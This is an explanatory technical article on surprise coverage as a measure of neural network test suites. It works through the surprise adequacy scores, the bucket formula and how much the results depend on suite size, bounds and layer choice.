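# Surprise Coverage as a Measure of Neural Network Test Suites

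## Test suites, coverage and surprise scores

Surprise coverage is a score for a neural network's test suite, the set of inputs used to test it. A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat" by passing numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed surprise coverage as a counterpart to the coverage scores long used for ordinary software. Each test input gets a number for how much it differs from the training data, as measured by the activity of the network's neurons. The suite's score depends on how much of the range of those numbers its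 inputs reach. A higher score does not by itself show that a suite is better, which could mean that its inputs differ more from one another or that they expose more of the network's mistakes.

### Coverage in ordinary software

A program that accepts two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. Testers run it on a few of them and compare the outputs with the results they expect. If every test passes, the program may be correct or the tests may be weak, and testers can't tell which from the pass rate. They therefore want a number that measures the quality of the test suite itself.

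A test adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a test suite is good enough. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) describes two uses for such a criterion, deciding when to stop testing and measuring the suite's quality. The most familiar criteria are coverage criteria, which count how many targets on a list the suite reaches. Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the same fraction for branches, the alternative paths a program can take after checking a condition.

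Suppose a ticket program contains the instruction "if the customer is over 65, apply the discount" and no instruction for anyone else. A single test with a 70-year-old customer runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the test takes only one of the two branches, so it would miss an error in what younger customers pay. Full branch coverage also requires a test with a younger customer. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) describes branch coverage as subsuming statement coverage, and calls a suite adequate for a criterion when it reaches 100%.

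The targets are the lines and branches of the code itself, so each missed target is one that no test has run. Regulators and standards bodies like this kind of measure. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepGauge* that a European standard for space software demands 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended at least 80% in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), but warned that very high coverage "guarantees little".

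One reason for the warning is that running a faulty line does not always produce a wrong output, and a test detects a wrong output only if it contains a check that would catch it. A suite with no checks at all can reach 100% coverage. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured both problems on programs written by large language models. They discarded the faults that almost any test would reveal and kept the hardest remaining fault for each programming task, 6,066 in all. For each criterion they then sampled 100 suites that matched the coverage of their whole pool of tests. Suites with maximal statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, meaning that the faulty program gave a different output from the correct one. Suites with maximal branch coverage triggered 38.9%. Mutation testing, in which testers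 plant small artificial defects and count how many the suite exposes, did no better, at 32.2%. The tests' own checks caught only 1–2% of the faults under any of the criteria. These figures are lower than they would be for a typical mix of faults, because the study selected hard ones, but they show that a suite can satisfy its criterion and still miss many faults.

### Early substitutes for neural networks

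Statement and branch coverage are nearly useless for a neural network. Its code is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so the same lines run for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The network distinguishes cats from lorries through its learned connection strengths, which don't give a tester a list of cases to check.

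Pei and colleagues treat a network's neurons as the items a test suite should cover. They define neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the suite. In their example, a picture of a red car raises the output of five of a small network's eight neurons above zero, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. A second picture that activated two of the other three would raise coverage to 7/8.

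Test inputs quickly reach every target when a criterion has only one per neuron, so Ma and colleagues wanted a finer criterion. For *k*-multisection neuron coverage, they record the lowest and highest output of each neuron over the training data, divide that interval into *k* equal sections, and treat every section of every neuron as a target. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, test inputs that produce outputs of 1, 3.5 and 3.9 reach two of its five sections. A network of eight neurons with *k* set to 1,000 has 8,000 targets.

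Both criteria again give testers a finite list of items to cover, but these items mean much less than lines of code do. A programmer can read an untested line and see what it is for, but nobody can do that with an individual neuron in a network of practical size. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore objected that it is hard to know what a tester gains by covering one more. They also objected that the criterion based on sections doesn't help testers choose between single inputs within the training ranges. An input gives each neuron one value, so it can reach at most one section per neuron, and every input within those ranges scores exactly 1/*k*, however strange it is.

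The analogy to code also has a weakness. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs which reach the same part of the program tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, argued that this assumption fails for neural networks. Their example is adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. Researchers kept proposing coverage criteria despite such doubts. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, collected 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and tabulated more than 40 criteria based on network internals, including surprise coverage.

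### Activation traces and surprise scores

Kim and colleagues kept the neurons' outputs as continuous values instead of sorting them into "on" and "off". They started from the activation trace, the vector of values that chosen neurons take when the network processes one input. If three neurons give 0.2, 1.4 and 0, the trace is (0.2, 1.4, 0). The chosen neurons usually make up a single layer. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) compared the trace to the values a function's variables hold while ordinary software runs. By this analogy, if two inputs have nearby traces, the network processes them in much the same way.

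A surprise score, called "surprise adequacy" (SA) in the original papers, measures how far an input's trace lies from the traces of the training data. For a classifier, the comparison usually includes only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new input. A picture classified as a cat can therefore get a high score if it is unusual among the training pictures classified as cats, even if it is ordinary among the training pictures as a whole.

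Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, LSA, uses an estimate of how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averages the bumps. If *f*(*x*) is the resulting density at the trace of input *x*, then

LSA(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*).

The minus sign makes rare traces score high. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2.

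Distance-based surprise adequacy, DSA, is a ratio of two nearest-neighbour distances and applies only to classifiers. Call the class that the network assigns to the new input *c*. The numerator is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in class *c*, the reference point. The denominator is the distance from that reference point to the nearest training trace in any other class:

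DSA(*x*) = (distance from *x* to its reference point) / (distance from the reference point to the nearest other class).

In an example with two neurons, the network labels a new picture "cat", and the picture's trace is (3, 4). The nearest cat trace in the training data is (0, 0), at a distance of 5. The nearest trace to (0, 0) from another class is a dog's, (6, 8), at a distance of 10. The score is 5/10 = 0.5.

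Kim and colleagues meant the ratio to indicate how close an input is to the boundary between classes, where they expected the valuable tests to be. It does so only roughly, because it does not measure direction. The picture at (3, 4) is halfway between cat and dog. A picture at (−3, −4), still labelled "cat" and nearest to the cat at (0, 0), would also score 0.5, although it lies on the side away from the dog.

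Kim and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis version, MDSA, in their 2020 study of road images. MDSA is the distance from the new trace to the average training trace, with less weight on directions in which the training traces vary a lot.

For a classifier, all three scores need only the network's own prediction for a test input, not the correct answer, which is a considerable advantage when correct answers are expensive. Kim and colleagues worked with images in which someone has to label every pixel as road, vehicle, lane marking and so on. They estimated from public price lists that labelling one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

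A surprise score depends on the trained network and the layer used to compute it, as well as on the input, and changing either the network or the layer can change the score considerably. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cited a case in which scores from the best layer separated unusual inputs from ordinary ones with a measure of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, while scores from another layer of the same network reached 0.82. They also found that retraining the same network design from different random starting values can change the scores markedly. No layer is a safe default. When Kim and colleagues tried every layer of several networks for detecting adversarial examples, the deepest layer, a common choice, was best in only 17 of 57 cases.

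### Why novelty, and how much of it

Kim and colleagues compared inputs with the training data because they expected a network to make more mistakes on inputs unlike those it had learned from. Their later experiments support this for single inputs. When they sorted test images by surprise score, accuracy fell as they added images with higher scores.

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* argues that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Inputs with too little surprise show only that the network can handle what it already knows, while testing inputs with too much wastes effort on cases that nobody would ever give the system, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. The paper calls for a suite that ranges from inputs close to the training data to inputs very different from it. Surprise coverage measures this spread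 by dividing the range of scores, up to a chosen maximum, into equal buckets and reporting the share of buckets that contain at least one input from the suite.

The evidence that surprise correlates with error is about individual inputs, but surprise coverage is meant to measure a whole test suite. A suite has properties that no single input has, so this evidence does not by itself show that surprise coverage is a good measure.

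### Novelty, diversity and the power to reveal faults

A test suite can be far from the training data, diverse, or good at exposing faults, and it can be any one of these without the others. For a driverless car's network, a hundred nearly identical photographs of one overturned lorry may be very unlike the training data, but they are hardly diverse. A thousand everyday street scenes from different towns are diverse, though all of them may closely resemble the training data. Which suite exposes more faults depends on what the network got wrong. It may handle the lorry well and fail on ordinary cyclists because someone mislabelled cyclists in the training data.

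The founding paper conflates novelty with diversity. Kim and colleagues argued that diversity is more meaningful when testers measure it against the training data, since networks tend to fail on inputs that are "unfamiliar, i.e., diverse". But an input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, while a suite is diverse, in the ordinary sense, if its inputs differ from one another. In the DSA example, the two cat pictures both score 0.5, so they fall into the same bucket and the second adds nothing to coverage. Yet their traces are 10 units apart, as far as the training cat is from the training dog.

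Aghababaeyan and colleagues distinguished the two ideas and deliberately chose measures of difference within a set. Their main measure, geometric diversity, represents each image as a vector of features from a separate, pretrained network and computes the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Similar images have vectors that point in almost the same direction, so the box is almost flat, and two identical images make its volume zero. The researchers note that standard deviation, another measure of difference within a set, can be larger for a suite made of two tight clumps, far apart, than for a suite in which every image differs from every other. A claim that one suite is "more diverse" than another should therefore name the measure.

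### What counts as a fault

In ordinary software, a fault is a defect in the code that a programmer can trace to a particular line. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug in a machine learning system as any imperfection that makes the system behave differently from what its users require. The paper locates these imperfections in the training data, the training program or the underlying software library. This definition is sensible but hard to apply in an experiment, because a tester who sees a cat labelled "dog" knows that something has gone wrong but cannot point to the defect that caused it.

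Researchers count stand-ins instead. The simplest is the misprediction, an input for which the network's output differs from the correct one. Mispredictions are easy to count once the inputs have labels, but many of them can come from the same weakness. If a network was trained on too few sevens with a crossbar, fifty such sevens in the suite produce fifty mispredictions that all reveal the same problem. Aghababaeyan and colleagues raised this objection by comparing the practice to ordinary testing, where testers look for many distinct faults rather than the highest failure rate.

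Their remedy was to group similar mispredictions and count each group as one fault. They gathered the inputs that a network got wrong from both the training and test data, described each by its image features and its true and predicted classes, and ran a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. On handwritten digits, the LeNet-5 network made 9,270 mispredictions, which fell into 85 clusters. On small photographs of objects, another network made 2,880, which fell into 187. The digit network thus made more than three times as many mispredictions but had fewer than half as many faults by the cluster count. The number of clusters is an estimate, because it depends on the algorithm's settings and leaves out mispredictions that belong to no cluster. The researchers chose the settings by using two standard quality scores and inspecting the results.

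Seeded defects have known causes because the experimenter plants them. DeepMutation, a tool that Zhang and colleagues describe, applies mutation testing to neural networks by altering the training data, the training program or the trained network itself. However, seeded defects may not resemble those that arise in real training.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as how coverage is counted. Many coverage studies use adversarial examples, which produce many mispredictions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider most of these inputs unrealistic, and think they test robustness (how well the network withstands deliberate tampering) more than accuracy on the data it will meet in use. They therefore ran their own comparison on natural inputs, which are collected images that nobody had altered to mislead the network.

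## How surprise coverage is calculated, with worked examples

Before calculating surprise coverage, a tester must set the highest surprise score that counts (*U*) and the number of equal buckets below it (*n*). Kim and colleagues chose both by hand in their experiments.

### The formula

In the 2018 definition by Kim and colleagues, the buckets divide the range from 0 to *U*. Bucket number *i* is the interval

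*bᵢ* = (*U*·(*i* − 1)/*n*, *U*·*i*/*n*].

The round bracket means that the bucket excludes its lower end, and the square bracket means that it includes its upper end. Neighbouring buckets therefore never overlap, and every score above 0 and up to *U* falls into exactly one of them. For a suite *X*, surprise coverage is

SC(*X*) = (number of buckets *bᵢ* that contain SA(*x*) for at least one input *x* in *X*) / *n*.

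All buckets have the same width, *T* = *U*/*n*. A score's bucket number is the score divided by *T*, rounded up to a whole number. With *U* = 2 and *n* = 10, the width is 0.2, so a score of 0.5 gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and belongs to bucket 3, which runs from just above 0.4 to 0.6.

An invented suite of eight inputs shows the whole calculation:

| Surprise score | Score divided by 0.2 | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
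| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.41 | 2.05 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1.20 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.70 | 13.5 | none |

The inputs reach buckets 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, which is five out of ten, so coverage is 50%. The scores 0.40 and 0.41 cover two buckets because a boundary falls between them, while 0.41 and 0.50 cover only one, even though they are further apart.

### Scores outside the range

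The inputs that scored 0 and 2.70 add nothing to coverage. DSA, the score based on nearest-neighbour distances, is zero when an input's activation trace is identical to that of a training input in the same class. This happens whenever someone scores a training input against a training set that still contains it. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for predicting how many of a network's faults a test suite will expose. The method needs scores for training inputs, so it removes each one from the reference data before scoring it.

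LSA, the score based on estimated likelihood, can be negative, because a density can be greater than 1 where many traces lie in a small region. For example, a density of 5 gives an LSA of −1.6. Under the 2018 formula, an input with a negative LSA covers no bucket, although it is among the most familiar inputs the network could receive. The formula therefore leaves out part of the range that a suite is supposed to span.

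In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues added a lower bound, *L*. The *n* buckets divide the range from *L* to *U*, each with a width of (*U* − *L*)/*n*, and an input counts if its score is above *L* and no higher than *U*. For LSA, they set *L* to −180 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and they counted scores from −70 to 0 for one network that steers a car. The examples below use the older formula, which is identical to the newer one when *L* = 0.

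The treatment of zero also matters when density estimation fails numerically, as it sometimes does. In the software for *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), such failures are very rare and produce a score of 0. The 2018 formula leaves an input with this score out of the count. With a negative lower bound, the 0 would fall into an ordinary bucket and could raise coverage, even though it doesn't measure how surprising the input is.

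At the upper end of the range, the formula treats a score just above *U* the same as one a thousand times higher. *Surprise Adequacy*, the manual page of the dnn-tip software library, describes an optional overflow bucket for all scores above *U*. With that option, the first input that scores above *U* can raise coverage, but later ones add nothing.

### At most one bucket per input

An input has one surprise score, so it covers at most one bucket. By contrast, in ordinary software coverage a single test may run thousands of statements, and in neuron coverage one picture can activate many neurons.

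A suite of *m* inputs can therefore cover at most *m* buckets, and there are only *n* buckets to cover. Its coverage cannot exceed

min(*m*, *n*)/*n*.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo's published code uses 1,000 buckets by default. Each input covers at most one bucket, so 100 inputs cannot score above 10%, and full coverage takes at least 1,000 inputs. If a suite of 100 inputs has 9% coverage and a suite of 5,000 has 60%, the small suite has covered 90 buckets out of a possible 100, and the large one has covered 600 out of a possible 1,000. The small suite is therefore closer to its maximum, even though its coverage is much lower.

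For the same reason, surprise coverage is useless for ranking single inputs. Weiss and Tonella wanted to order test inputs so that people could label the most useful ones first. A common method ranks each input by the coverage it achieves alone. They used 1,000 buckets and set the upper bound from the scores in the test data, so every input fell into exactly one bucket and had a coverage of 1/1,000. Ranking by coverage would have been equivalent to random ordering, even though the inputs' surprise scores differed. They therefore tested two alternatives, ordering inputs by their raw scores and choosing inputs that covered new buckets.

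Adding an input to a suite never lowers its coverage, because filled buckets stay filled. Coverage rises by 1/*n* if the new input's score falls into an empty bucket and otherwise stays the same. Merging a suite that has 30% coverage with one that has 40% gives a suite with between 40% and 70%, depending on how many filled buckets they share. A blurred, mislabelled or meaningless image raises coverage as much as a carefully chosen one if its score falls into an empty bucket.

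Only the first input in each bucket counts toward coverage. With ten buckets, a suite of 1,000 inputs has 100% coverage whether it has 100 inputs in each bucket or 991 in the first and one in each of the other nine. The second suite provides very little evidence about how the network handles surprising inputs, because one correct answer at a given level of surprise could be luck.

### Why the buckets differ from lines of code

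Kim and colleagues warned that, despite the word "coverage", surprise coverage has no finite set of targets. A program has a fixed number of statements, but an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising, so surprise scores have no natural maximum and the upper bound sets an artificial one. They compared this to path coverage, which counts complete routes through a program. Because a loop can repeat any number of times, the number of routes may be infinite, and testers have to set a limit before they can calculate a percentage.

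According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), *U* is also meant to filter out irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. The filter is rough because it uses only the score. A real traffic sign half hidden by snow might score above *U*, and a picture of an apple might score below it if the network processes it much like a red sign.

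The lack of natural targets also means that some buckets may be impossible to fill. The formula creates *n* buckets even if no realistic input would land in some of them. Ordinary programs can similarly contain branches that no input can reach, but a programmer can read a branch's condition and sometimes prove that it is never true. A surprise bucket has no such condition to read. If it is empty, the suite may have a gap, or no sensible input may produce that level of surprise, so 100% coverage is not always a reasonable goal.

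They also warn about suite reduction, which means removing tests without losing coverage. For ordinary software, this is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the smallest group of tests that together reach every target. Suppose a program has six statements. Test A runs statements 2 to 5, test B runs 1 to 3, and test C runs 4 to 6. A tester who starts with A because it runs the most statements will still need B for statement 1 and C for statement 6, even though B and C alone cover all six. With thousands of overlapping tests, finding the best combination can be very hard.

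Surprise coverage removes this difficulty because each input covers at most one bucket. To reduce a suite, a tester keeps only one input from each occupied bucket. If 5,000 inputs occupy 600 buckets, the smallest suite with the same coverage has 600 inputs.

Surprise coverage doesn't help a tester decide which input in a bucket to keep. If a bucket contains 40 inputs, coverage is the same whichever one remains, even if one is a mislabelled photograph and another is the only picture of a cyclist in the suite. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that redundancy has a weaker sense here than in structural coverage. Tests that take the same branch run the same piece of code, while inputs in the same surprise bucket are only about equally unusual, each compared with the training data for its own class.

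### Ten copies of one image against ten different digits

A constructed example shows how much coverage can differ from ordinary diversity. Again let *U* = 2 and *n* = 10. One suite consists of ten copies of a single handwritten digit, each with more noise than the last, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Another suite consists of ten ordinary digits, zero through nine, each written by a different person, and all its scores are between 0.41 and 0.59.

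| Suite | Scores | Buckets reached | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten noisy copies of one digit | 0.1, 0.3, …, 1.9 | All ten | 100% |
| Ten different ordinary digits | All from 0.41 to 0.59 | Bucket 3 only | 10% |

The suite of ten different digits has the lowest coverage possible for inputs within the range, and the noisy copies have the highest, even though most people would call the ten digits more diverse. The scores are invented, and it would take an experiment to show whether real noisy copies spread out like this, but the formula allows it.

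Coverage uses only the surprise scores, and a score holds far less information than the activation trace it comes from. In the layer that Kim and colleagues used for their digit network in 2023, a trace has 128 values. The surprise score reduces these to one number, and sorting the scores into buckets then discards that number's exact size. After that, there is no way to tell which image was which, what class the network assigned to each, or in which direction its trace differed from the training data.

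The earlier two-neuron example, with a training cat at (0, 0) and a dog 10 units away at (6, 8), shows how direction is lost. For any new picture that the network labels "cat" and whose nearest training cat is the one at (0, 0), DSA is the distance from (0, 0) divided by 10. Bucket 3 therefore contains every such picture that is more than 4 and at most 6 units from (0, 0), whatever its direction. Two pictures in the same direction, at distances of 3.9 and 4.1, are only 0.2 units apart but fall into different buckets.

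Ten pictures on one straight line could cover all ten buckets. Suppose the line runs from (0, 0) directly away from the dog, and the pictures lie at distances of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 from (0, 0). If the network labels them all "cat" and the cat at (0, 0) is the nearest cat to each, their scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Coverage is 100%, although the pictures differ in only one direction and none is close to the boundary between cats and dogs.

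The other surprise scores discard information in a similar way. Two traces that are far apart get the same LSA if the estimated density is the same at both. MDSA, which measures distance from the average training trace, is equal for all traces on an oval surface around that average. For classifiers, more information is lost because each input is usually compared only with training data from its predicted class. A picture that is unusual for a cat and one that is unusual for a lorry can therefore get the same score and fall in the same bucket. A test suite can reach 100% coverage even if the network labels every picture in it "cat".

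Kim and colleagues describe a suite with high surprise coverage as diverse and as ranging from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. They are right about the range, because high coverage guarantees a wide spread of surprise scores. But the formula does not guarantee diversity if that means inputs that differ from one another in content, class or how the network processes them.

### What the spread of scores is good for

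A wide spread of scores is still worth having. The simplest alternative would be to average the surprise scores of a suite, but the average is the same for many suites that a tester would want to distinguish. Three more constructed suites, each of ten inputs, have an average score of exactly 1.0:

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10% |
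| Five at 0.1 and five at 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 20% |
| 0.1, 0.3, …, 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 100% |

These suites have the same average surprise. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is highest for the suite that contains only very familiar and very strange inputs, but coverage is highest for the suite that includes every level of surprise.

Kim and colleagues wanted a test suite to include inputs ranging from familiar to surprising. A tester who tried to maximise average surprise would collect only the strangest inputs available and would learn little about everyday performance. To maximise coverage, the tester must also include familiar inputs, where a mistake might reveal a basic problem such as wrong labels in the training data. Inputs in the middle can help show how unusual an input can be before the network begins to fail.

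Even the ten noisy copies have a use. If the network reads the first six correctly and the last four incorrectly, the tester learns roughly how much noise the network can withstand on that digit. The tester couldn't learn this from ten different clean digits, though those would be better for finding out whether the network confuses fours with nines. The noisy copies get higher surprise coverage whichever of these the tester wants to find out.

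Coverage also helps testers decide which inputs to add, which an average of 1.0 does not. If the bucket between 0.8 and 1.0 is empty, the tester can score a large collection of unlabelled images, pick a few that fall into that range, and pay to have only those labelled.

### The effect of suite size

Coverage tends to rise with the number of inputs even when they all come from the same source, such as a camera on a car or a large collection of photographs. To calculate by how much, suppose a tester draws *m* inputs independently at random, each with probability *pᵢ* of landing in bucket *i*.

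A single draw misses bucket *i* with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. All *m* draws miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ, so at least one hits it with probability 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of occupied buckets. The sum is valid although the buckets are not independent of one another, because the expected value of a total is always the total of the expected values. Dividing by *n* gives

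expected coverage = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ],

where Σ means the sum over all *n* buckets.

Another invented source sends 91% of its inputs to one of ten buckets and 1% to each of the other nine. With ten inputs, the common bucket is almost certain to be occupied, and the probability that any given rare bucket is occupied is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The expected number of occupied buckets is therefore about 1 + 9 × 0.096 = 1.86, so expected coverage is about 19%. With 100 inputs, the probability for each rare bucket rises to about 0.634 and expected coverage to about 67%. The table compares this source with an invented one that sends 10% of its inputs to each bucket.

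| Inputs drawn | Expected coverage, uneven source | Expected coverage, even source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 19% | 65% |
| 30 | 33% | 96% |
| 100 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 96% | almost 100% |

Coverage rises from one row to the next only because the tester draws more inputs from the uneven source, whose hundredth input is no more likely to be unusual than its first. One hundred inputs from the uneven source have slightly higher expected coverage than ten from the even source, although the even source produces a much better spread of surprise. The even source's advantage is obvious when each source supplies ten inputs.

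A suite needs more inputs to cover more buckets. If each random input were equally likely to land in any of 1,000 buckets, 1,000 inputs would cover only about 63% of the buckets on average, because many would land in buckets already covered. Covering every bucket would take about 7,500 inputs on average. Real inputs are likely to be spread less evenly, in which case a suite would need even more.

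The same mathematics appears in ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for species, where each test input is like an animal caught in a survey and coverage is the proportion of species found so far. Surprise coverage fits the version of this model in which each input belongs to only one species, its bucket. Statement coverage needs a version in which an input can belong to many species, because one test can run many statements.

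Statement coverage also grows as testing continues. When Böhme ran an automatic test generator on an image-decoding library, statement coverage was 61.5% after one minute and 97.1% after a day. Suite size is therefore a problem for both measures, but it limits surprise coverage more because each new input can fill only one bucket.

Ecologists distinguish the number of species in a forest from how evenly the animals are divided among them. Surprise coverage records only the number. One standard measure of evenness, which Böhme also uses, is

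−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *n*.

Evenness equals 1 when every bucket is equally likely and approaches 0 when almost all inputs fall into one bucket. The even source above has an evenness of 1, and the uneven source has 0.22. With enough inputs, both sources approach 100% coverage, so their coverage scores become nearly equal despite the large difference in evenness.

Methods from ecology could help testers judge how much of a coverage figure depends on suite size. Böhme describes an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. To apply it to surprise coverage, a tester would divide the number of buckets that contain exactly one input by the number of inputs in the suite. The result estimates the probability that the next input will fill a new bucket. After 100 draws from the uneven source, a tester would expect about 3.3 buckets with exactly one input, which gives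 an estimate of 3.3%. The true probability is then also about 3.3% on average, down from 8.1% after ten draws.

A related formula estimates how many buckets the source can reach at all, which would help with the problem of buckets that stay empty. Let *s* be the number of occupied buckets, *f*₁ the number that contain exactly one input, and *f*₂ the number that contain exactly two. The estimate is

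*s* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Suppose 100 inputs occupy seven buckets, three of which contain one input and two of which contain two. The estimate is 7 + 0.99 × 9/4, or about 9.2 reachable buckets. The correct number in the uneven example is ten. A tester would then have reason to expect more inputs from the same source to raise coverage. If no bucket contained just one input, the estimate would equal the number of buckets already occupied, and the remaining buckets might be unreachable from that source.

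These estimates assume that the source stays the same. The assumption fails if a tester looks for inputs to fill an empty bucket, or adds noise to images until their scores change. Böhme makes the same point about test generators that use earlier results to choose their next inputs.

Suite size also makes it harder to show that higher coverage exposes more faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured fault detection using Aghababaeyan and colleagues' clusters of mispredicted inputs. They calculated the share of clusters from which a suite contains at least one input. Surprise coverage is calculated the same way, with buckets instead of clusters, so both measures tend to rise as a suite grows.

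Suppose that a network has 20 fault clusters, that each random input has a 0.5% chance of belonging to any given one, and that an input's cluster is unrelated to its surprise score. A suite of ten inputs would find 5% of the clusters on average, and a suite of 100 would find 39%. If the inputs come from the uneven source, expected surprise coverage also rises, from 19% to 67%. A researcher who plotted small and large suites together would therefore find a strong relationship between coverage and faults, but would find none among suites of 100 inputs.

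Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew 300 subsets at each of many sizes, until the share of clusters found ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. This suits their purpose of predicting how well any given test suite detects faults. But to find out whether surprise coverage adds information beyond the number of inputs, researchers have to compare suites of the same size.

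## How the upper bound and the number of buckets have been chosen

Two suites of the same size can get different coverage scores because of the settings rather than the inputs. Besides the upper bound *U* and the number of buckets *n*, a tester has to choose which layer of the network supplies the activation traces. Kim and colleagues made all three choices by hand for the coverage experiment in their founding paper, which they released in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They used 1,000 buckets throughout, but their bounds for LSA varied by a factor of 400:

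| Network | Score | Layer | Upper bound *U* | Bucket width *U*/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LSA | activation_3 | 2,000 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | LSA | activation_3 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Dave-2 (steers a car) | LSA | block1_conv2 | 150 | 0.15 |
| Chauffeur (steers a car) | LSA | convolution2d_11 | 5 | 0.005 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | DSA | none listed | 2.0 | 0.002 |

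The steering networks have no DSA settings because they are not classifiers. The paper gives no rule for choosing any of these numbers. The layer also changed between experiments. For the CIFAR-10 network, Kim and colleagues computed LSA from the sixth activation layer to sort test images by surprise, from the third to measure coverage, and from the fifth to choose images for further training.

### Why percentages from different networks are not comparable

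With these settings, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 29.5% of the LSA buckets, and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images covered 46.2%. The higher percentage doesn't mean that the CIFAR-10 images test their network more thoroughly, because each percentage depends on the chosen upper bound and bucket width. The MNIST images filled 295 buckets, each 2 units wide, and the CIFAR-10 images filled 462 buckets, each 0.1 wide. If Kim and colleagues had set the MNIST upper bound at 4,000 and kept the width at 2, MNIST coverage would have fallen to 14.75%, unless some images scored above 2,000.

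Giving both networks the same bound would not help, because LSA has no common unit. Imagine an engineer who doubles every output of one layer and halves the connection strengths that carry those outputs to the next. The two changes cancel, so the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. But every distance between traces in that layer has doubled, and the training traces are spread more thinly. The density falls by a factor of 2 for each of the *d* neurons in the trace, or 2ᵈ in all. Since LSA is minus the logarithm of the density, every score rises by

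*d* × ln 2.

For a trace of 128 neurons, that is about 89. With a bound of 100, an input that used to score 50 would now score 139 and no longer count, although nothing about the network's behaviour had changed. (The calculation assumes that the width of the bumps in the density estimate grows with the spread of the data, as it does under the rule that Kim and colleagues used.)

DSA does not have this problem, because it divides one distance by another and the doubling cancels out. MDSA also stays the same, because it measures distance relative to how much the training traces vary. The cancellation in DSA may be why the same bound of 2.0 could be used for two networks whose LSA bounds were 2,000 and 100. DSA percentages still aren't comparable between networks, because the scores also depend on how tightly packed each network's classes are.

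Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, ran the same images through several networks with the same bucket width. They counted the buckets filled by the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but not by the training images. With LSA buckets 1 unit wide, the count was 164 for MobileNet, 196 for ResNet and 400 for VGG. The images were identical, so the differences come from the networks.

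The choice of layer can change which inputs count as surprising. Kim and colleagues generated adversarial digits by five methods and measured how well LSA distinguished them from ordinary digits, on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The layer they chose for MNIST coverage had the lowest score of the four layers for four of the five methods. For the Carlini–Wagner method, it scored 0.38, while the other three layers all scored 0.99. A score below 0.5 means that the adversarial digits usually looked less surprising than ordinary ones, so the Carlini–Wagner digits would tend to fall into lower buckets than ordinary digits on the chosen layer and into higher buckets on the others.

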